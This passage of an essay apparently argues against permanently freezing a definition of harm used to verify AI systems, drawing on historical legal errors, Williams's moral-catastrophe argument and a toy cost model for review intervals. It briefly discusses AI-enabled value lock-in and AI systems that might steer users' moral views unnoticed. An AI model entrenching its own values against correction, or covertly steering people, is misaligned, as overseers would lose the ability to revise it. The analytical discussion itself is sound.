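Retraining did best on two of the three tasks, including the one designed to reward prediction. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and say their models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. On some groups of questions, the models for all nine centuries gave very similar answers, perhaps because the modern base model still influenced their answers. Where the answers barely differ between centuries, a system can score well without having to follow much change in values.

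The scoring also treats later values as better. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but two of their tasks reward resemblance to later centuries, whatever people believed then. With ten-year steps, a system could have earned points in the 1920s for predicting Virginia's compulsory sterilisation law, which was in force from 1924 to 1974. The tasks would miss that law altogether if the steps were a hundred years long, because it began and ended within the same century.

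One of the 19 numbers measures concern for protecting vulnerable people from harm. A Victorian father who caned his son for the boy's own good and a modern father who refuses to cane his son could both score highly on it, so it would not distinguish between them.

Models trained from scratch would make better stand-ins for people of the past. Yakura and colleagues suggest building a series with training cutoffs spread between 1900 and 2000. Researchers could then use the models' answers to estimate when printed views of a given act began to change, and compare that date with the date the law changed. For rape in marriage, the series would start too late to show the campaign of the 1850s, but it might show whether the subject disappeared from print afterwards, as Hasday argues.

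Extrapolating from such a series still could not produce an idea that nobody had yet put into words. Qiu and colleagues recognise this problem and think new concepts have been a main source of moral progress. A forecaster in 1960 could have extended the trend in attitudes to wife-beating and predicted that people would tolerate less of it. That forecast would not have included the offence of controlling or coercive behaviour, which developed after women in refuges described how they had lived.

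## What would freezing today's definition cost, and what would it protect?

We can easily list the errors in a definition of harm from 1960 because later judges and legislators found them. There is good reason to expect errors in a definition written in 2026 too, although nobody can list them yet. Freezing that definition would preserve its errors along with everything it gets right.

### Is there probably a serious error today?

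The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that modern Western society is probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He calls a wrong a moral catastrophe if it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to an insult), it affects very many people, and much of society shares responsibility for it.

One of Williams's arguments is inductive. Nearly every earlier society did terrible things that its members thought acceptable. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams doubts that his own generation is the first to have got everything right, because the parents of such a generation would probably have got nearly everything right, and his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

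His other argument needs no history. Suppose someone lists 15 current practices and is 95% confident that each of them is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgments are independent, the probability that all of them are correct is

$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46.$$

A person can be confident that each practice on the list isn't catastrophic and still think that at least one of them probably is.

Williams calls this figure conservative. A full list would be longer, and some errors exclude each other, since a country cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded one another, the probability of having made none would fall to 1 − 15 × 0.05 = 0.25. But errors can also occur together, since someone with a mistaken basic view of ethics may be wrong about most of the list. If the 15 judgments were either all right or all wrong, the probability would be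 0.95. The argument gives a good reason for doubt, but the 46% figure assumes that the errors are independent, which nobody can check.

Williams writes for readers who believe in moral facts, so a relativist can reject the whole argument. Others may object that he condemns the past by today's standards, but if those standards are wrong, today's definition already contains an error, so the objection doesn't support freezing it. A better objection is that modern societies have a free press, elections and courts, which make large errors easier to notice than they were in Rome. That probably makes a large error less likely today. But England had all three in 1960, when a husband could still legally force his wife to have sex.

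Some of the wrongs on Williams's list would not show an error in a definition of harm. Giving too little to the world's poor, for example, may be a failure to benefit them, and the causal definition of harm is meant to exclude failures to benefit.

### Warning signs

The four historical cases have features in common that a drafter could have noticed at the time:

- People had organised against the rule. Lucy Stone and others campaigned for wives in the 1850s, and women's refuges were collecting accounts of psychological abuse long before it became an offence.
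- The rule made an express exception for one group. It exempted husbands and parents from the law of assault or rape, and it excluded two men from the freedom that other consenting adults had in private. Psychological abuse fits less well, because English judges left out ordinary distress by interpreting a general phrase.
- Other legal systems disagreed. France had no law against sodomy after 1791, and Sweden banned smacking in 1979.
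- The people whom the rule hurt had little say in it. Wives could not vote in 1860, children still can't, and a gay man who spoke up in 1950 risked attracting the police.

These signs also appear in disputes where the critics turned out to be wrong. Victorian campaigners against compulsory smallpox vaccination were well organised, and in 1898 Parliament let parents who objected claim an exemption for their babies, who had no say. Doctors have not since concluded that the vaccine did more harm than good. So the signs suggest where people may want to revise a definition, but not who is right.

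Three of the disputes that Williams mentions show how the signs apply today.

| Sign | Abortion | Killing animals for food | Imprisonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised dissent | On both sides | Animal rights groups | Groups that want fewer prisoners, and groups that want longer sentences |
| Express exception | Most bans exempt a danger to the woman's life, and where abortion is legal, homicide law does not cover it | Many American states exempt customary farming from their cruelty laws | The US constitution bans forced labour except as a punishment for crime |
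| Disagreement between legal systems | Between countries, and between American states | Between countries, over cages and slaughter | The United States imprisons a far larger share of its people than Britain or Canada |
| People or animals without a say | Foetuses, according to opponents; women living under laws made mostly by men, according to supporters | The animals | Prisoners, most of whom cannot vote in American elections |

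A frozen definition of harm could be wrong in either direction about abortion and about killing animals. If foetuses have the same right to life as adults, Williams writes, the United States has tolerated about a million killings a year. If they don't, about a million women who become pregnant by accident each year may be giving up careers and education because their culture wrongly taught them that they should. Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, that is as wrong as killing a million people. But if animals don't matter morally, a definition that counted their deaths as harm would stop AI systems from helping farmers, butchers and cooks with ordinary work.

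Williams estimates that at least 1.5 million American prisoners would be free if the United States imprisoned people at the same rate as Britain, Canada or Mexico. Some people would answer that shorter sentences fail the victims of crime.

All three disputes show all four signs, so a drafter can't decide which to worry about most by counting signs. The signs would at least be a reason to mark these parts of the definition for early review. Leaving these parts blank is not neutral, because when someone asks an AI system to help arrange an abortion, it must either help or refuse.

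The signs can't identify errors that nobody has raised. In Williams's deliberately strange example, each half of the human brain might contain its own mind, with one giving orders to the other. The United States could then have 300 million enslaved minds, with nobody campaigning for them.

### How AI could keep a definition in force

A new judge, a new legislature or a revolution usually changes a bad statute eventually. The philosopher William MacAskill worries that AI could end such changes. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares society to molten glass that people can still shape but that may cool and set. He thinks moral views now compete much as they did in ancient China during the Hundred Schools of Thought, and that new technology could end this diversity. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a blog post that quotes both passages, calls his underlying claims contentious.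 It also points out that the same era is known as the Warring States period, so the competition between ideas came with constant war.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define the danger more exactly in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). In their definition, global value lock-in has happened once all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than they might have adopted before, and are very unlikely to adopt any others. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, would make it technically possible for lock-in to last millions of years.

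To keep a definition of harm in force that long, an institution would first have to store it without errors, which is the easy part. Suppose damage has a 1% chance of corrupting each copy of a digit, independently of the other copies. A computer that keeps three copies and goes by the majority will read the wrong digit about 0.03% of the time, or about 0.001% with five copies.

New cases would keep arising that the text did not settle. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing minds as well as the text. An AI system could discuss many kinds of borderline cases with the original drafters, and later predict what they would have thought of a new one. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

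Under a frozen definition, judges in the 1990s could not have read "bodily harm" to include psychiatric illness, because the drafters would have fixed its meaning in 1861.

The institution would also have to prevent its AI systems from changing their views as they learned. It could reload an original copy to check the others, or let many copies vote. It could also keep the systems from seeing any argument that might change their views. Finnveden and colleagues note that an extreme version of this policy would halt progress in philosophy.

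People's values might stop changing too. MacAskill expects that people will be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their own children. Moral opinion may improve partly because each generation grows up with somewhat different views. If so, people who design their successors to agree with them would remove that source of change and could entrench the prevailing norms, even without a dictator.

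Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely, and they admit they cannot rule out every source of drift. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he objects that a long life does not keep values stable, since firms, cities and nations outlive their members and still change. He thinks lasting lock-in would require one power to take over the world, and he is sceptical of scenarios in which an AI system does so.

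A frozen definition of harm in one company's product is far from global lock-in, because customers can switch to another product and the company can withdraw its own. The danger would be greater if nearly all developers verified their systems against the same specification and governments banned any system that failed it.

Milder versions of the problem can occur without AGI. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned of "value-lock" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). A language model learns from existing text, and they thought even large companies could not afford to retrain one often enough to keep up with changing social views. Products built on the model could then reinforce older and less inclusive ideas. Qiu and colleagues add that training on human feedback does not prevent lock-in, because the people giving it have the moral blind spots of their time.

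*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the more optimistic view that developers monitor language models more closely than people monitor one another, and can easily retrain a model that keeps making the same mistake. That seems right for mistakes developers recognise. But a developer in 1960 who checked a model's answers on marriage against the law or the leading textbooks would have accepted the answer that a husband cannot rape his wife.

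### What would the delay cost?

A frozen definition adds to the damage only when it lags behind the law, which is slow itself. Let $D$ be the number of years between a change in the law and the same change in the definition. Let $h$ be the number of people whom the error affects each year, and $s$ the share of the relevant decisions that AI systems with the frozen definition govern. The number of people affected by the extra delay is then

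$$\text{cost} = D \times h \times s.$$

If drafters in England had frozen a definition of harm in 1960, it would have missed a real harm, rape within marriage, which the House of Lords recognised in 1991. It would also have included a false harm, sex between men, which Parliament partly legalised in 1967. We assume, with invented numbers, that each error affects 10,000 people a year and that the frozen systems govern a fifth of the decisions. We also assume that each review brings the definition into line with that year's law. The table totals the effects of these errors from 1960 to 2060.

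| Policy | Missed harm: extra delay | Missed harm: people affected | False harm: extra delay | False harm: people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every 10 years | 9 years, until 2000 | 18,000 | 3 years, until 1970 | 6,000 |
| Review every 30 years | 29 years, until 2020 | 58,000 | 23 years, until 1990 | 46,000 |
| Permanent freeze | 69 years by 2060 | 138,000 | 93 years by 2060 | 186,000 |

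The 30-year schedule produces a long delay on marital rape because one review falls in 1990, a year before the judges changed the law, and the next isn't until 2020. On average, the law will change about halfway between two reviews, so the expected delay is five years with 10-year reviews and fifteen years with 30-year reviews. With a permanent freeze, the delay keeps growing.

Reviews cost something too, since developers have to verify their systems again and everyone else has to learn the new rules. Let $c$ be the cost of one review, measured as the equivalent number of people affected, and let $\lambda$ be the number of such legal changes per year. With a review every $R$ years, the reviews cost $c/R$ a year and the delay costs $\lambda h s R/2$ a year. The total is lowest when

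$$R = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h s}}.$$

If the law corrects one such error every 25 years, and the burden of a review is counted as equal to the harm to 4,000 affected people, the best interval between reviews in this example is ten years. If the frozen systems govern four-fifths of the decisions instead of one-fifth, the best interval falls to five years. Developers who want to reuse one specification everywhere would therefore need to revise it more often.

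This calculation leaves out the definition's effect on the law. If AI advisers spent decades telling wives that forced sex did them no harm, fewer wives might complain, and judges might take longer to change the rule. Freezing the definition would then do more harm than calculated here.

It also assumes that every change in the law corrects an error. Virginia's sterilisation law, in force from 1924 to 1974, introduced one. If a definition of harm had been frozen there in 1920 and updated to match the law at each review, it would have reflected the sterilisation law from 1930 to 1980 with reviews every 10 years, and from 1950 to 1980 with reviews every 30 years. A permanently frozen definition would never have reflected it.

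Williams recommends sunset clauses, which end a policy unless people who have lived with it choose to keep it. A specification could include one. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment to the American constitution, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject. Congress passed it in 1861, hoping to prevent a civil war, but the states did not ratify it.

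### The case for freezing

Anyone who can revise a definition of harm can also make it worse. In Mali, a definition that followed the law would have started to count gay sex as a harm in 2024. Companies may also abuse revisions, since a developer whose product keeps failing verification has a reason to ask for a narrower definition.

People also know what a frozen guarantee covers. A hospital that bought a verified system in 2026 could rely on the same guarantee in 2036. Rival governments would not have to worry that the other side had rewritten the text to suit itself.

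Some prohibitions, such as those on murder and poisoning, seem stable enough to freeze. A drafter could freeze a ban on killing and maiming and leave everything else open to revision.

Even the core rule against killing has changed, mostly in whom it protects. In 1669 Virginia's assembly passed a law under which a master who killed a slave while punishing him for resistance had not committed a felony, although killing a free person was a serious crime. The exceptions have also changed. Many countries have abolished the death penalty, and several have legalised assisted dying. Anyone who freezes the rule "never kill a person" must still decide who counts as a person, which is a large part of the disputes about abortion and animals.

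*Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) contrasts the view that ethics has a final answer, which people could in principle find, with the view that it always remains a work in progress. Someone would have a good moral reason to permanently freeze today's entire definition of harm only if they held the first view and also believed that the definition contained the answer.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reply to the objection that AI systems built on current values would perpetuate current moral failures. They agree that people should change the goals they give to AI systems as they discover moral mistakes, but they think that letting those goals drift unintentionally would be a serious mistake. The goals of systems that keep learning could drift because the systems imitate one another, for example, or because competition favours systems with certain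 goals. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about ethics is no reason to delay work on controlling AI, because nobody will achieve any values if humanity does not survive.

This suggests freezing the definition so that people can change it but the AI system can't. Finnveden and colleagues propose something similar for institutions, which they think could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. MacAskill argues that people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, and he calls this the lock-in paradox. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to protect moral debate in this way might itself end that debate.

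Revision would also be harder to tell from drift if AI systems advised the people who revise the definition. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes systems that do moral philosophy and point out inconsistencies in existing views, so that people can improve their values before anything locks those values in. In 1960, such a system might have found the contradiction about a wife's consent that Lord Emslie pointed out in 1989. It might also have steered its users towards whatever its training favoured, and they might not have noticed.

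### How developers revise their rules now

The large AI companies have not frozen the written rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, is written in ordinary language, so OpenAI can revise it without invalidating a proof. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements, lists a fifth.

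| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Clearer statement of which rules no user or developer can override; new rules for AI agents, such as preferring reversible actions |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on self-harm extended to delusions and mania; new section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the AI system |
| 18 December 2025 | Special principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
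| 18 August 2026 | More on relationships with teenagers; new section on being clear about what a model can do |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganised around five values, one of them harm minimisation; more guidance on judgment in unfamiliar situations |

OpenAI's October 2025 revision comes closest to changing what counts as harm. Legislators had already listed isolating a partner from friends among the typical effects of domestic abuse. OpenAI applied a similar idea to chatbots that people treat as companions, which few drafters would have thought of ten years earlier. A definition frozen in September 2025 could easily have missed this kind of harm.

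Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The earlier version was mainly a list of principles, while the new one explains the reasons for them at much greater length. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties, and leaves most other decisions to the model's judgment. Anthropic warns in it that parts of the document will probably look wrong in retrospect. This is roughly the compromise of fixing a core and leaving the rest open to revision, except that Anthropic can also revise the core.

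Outsiders have some influence on these documents. OpenAI based several of its September 2025 changes on public comments. It has also placed a version of the Model Spec in the public domain and said it planned to publish new versions regularly, which lets anyone compare them. But each company decides when to revise its rules and which comments to accept. Either could remove a harm from its rules as quickly as OpenAI added emotional reliance, usually without needing a court or legislature to agree.
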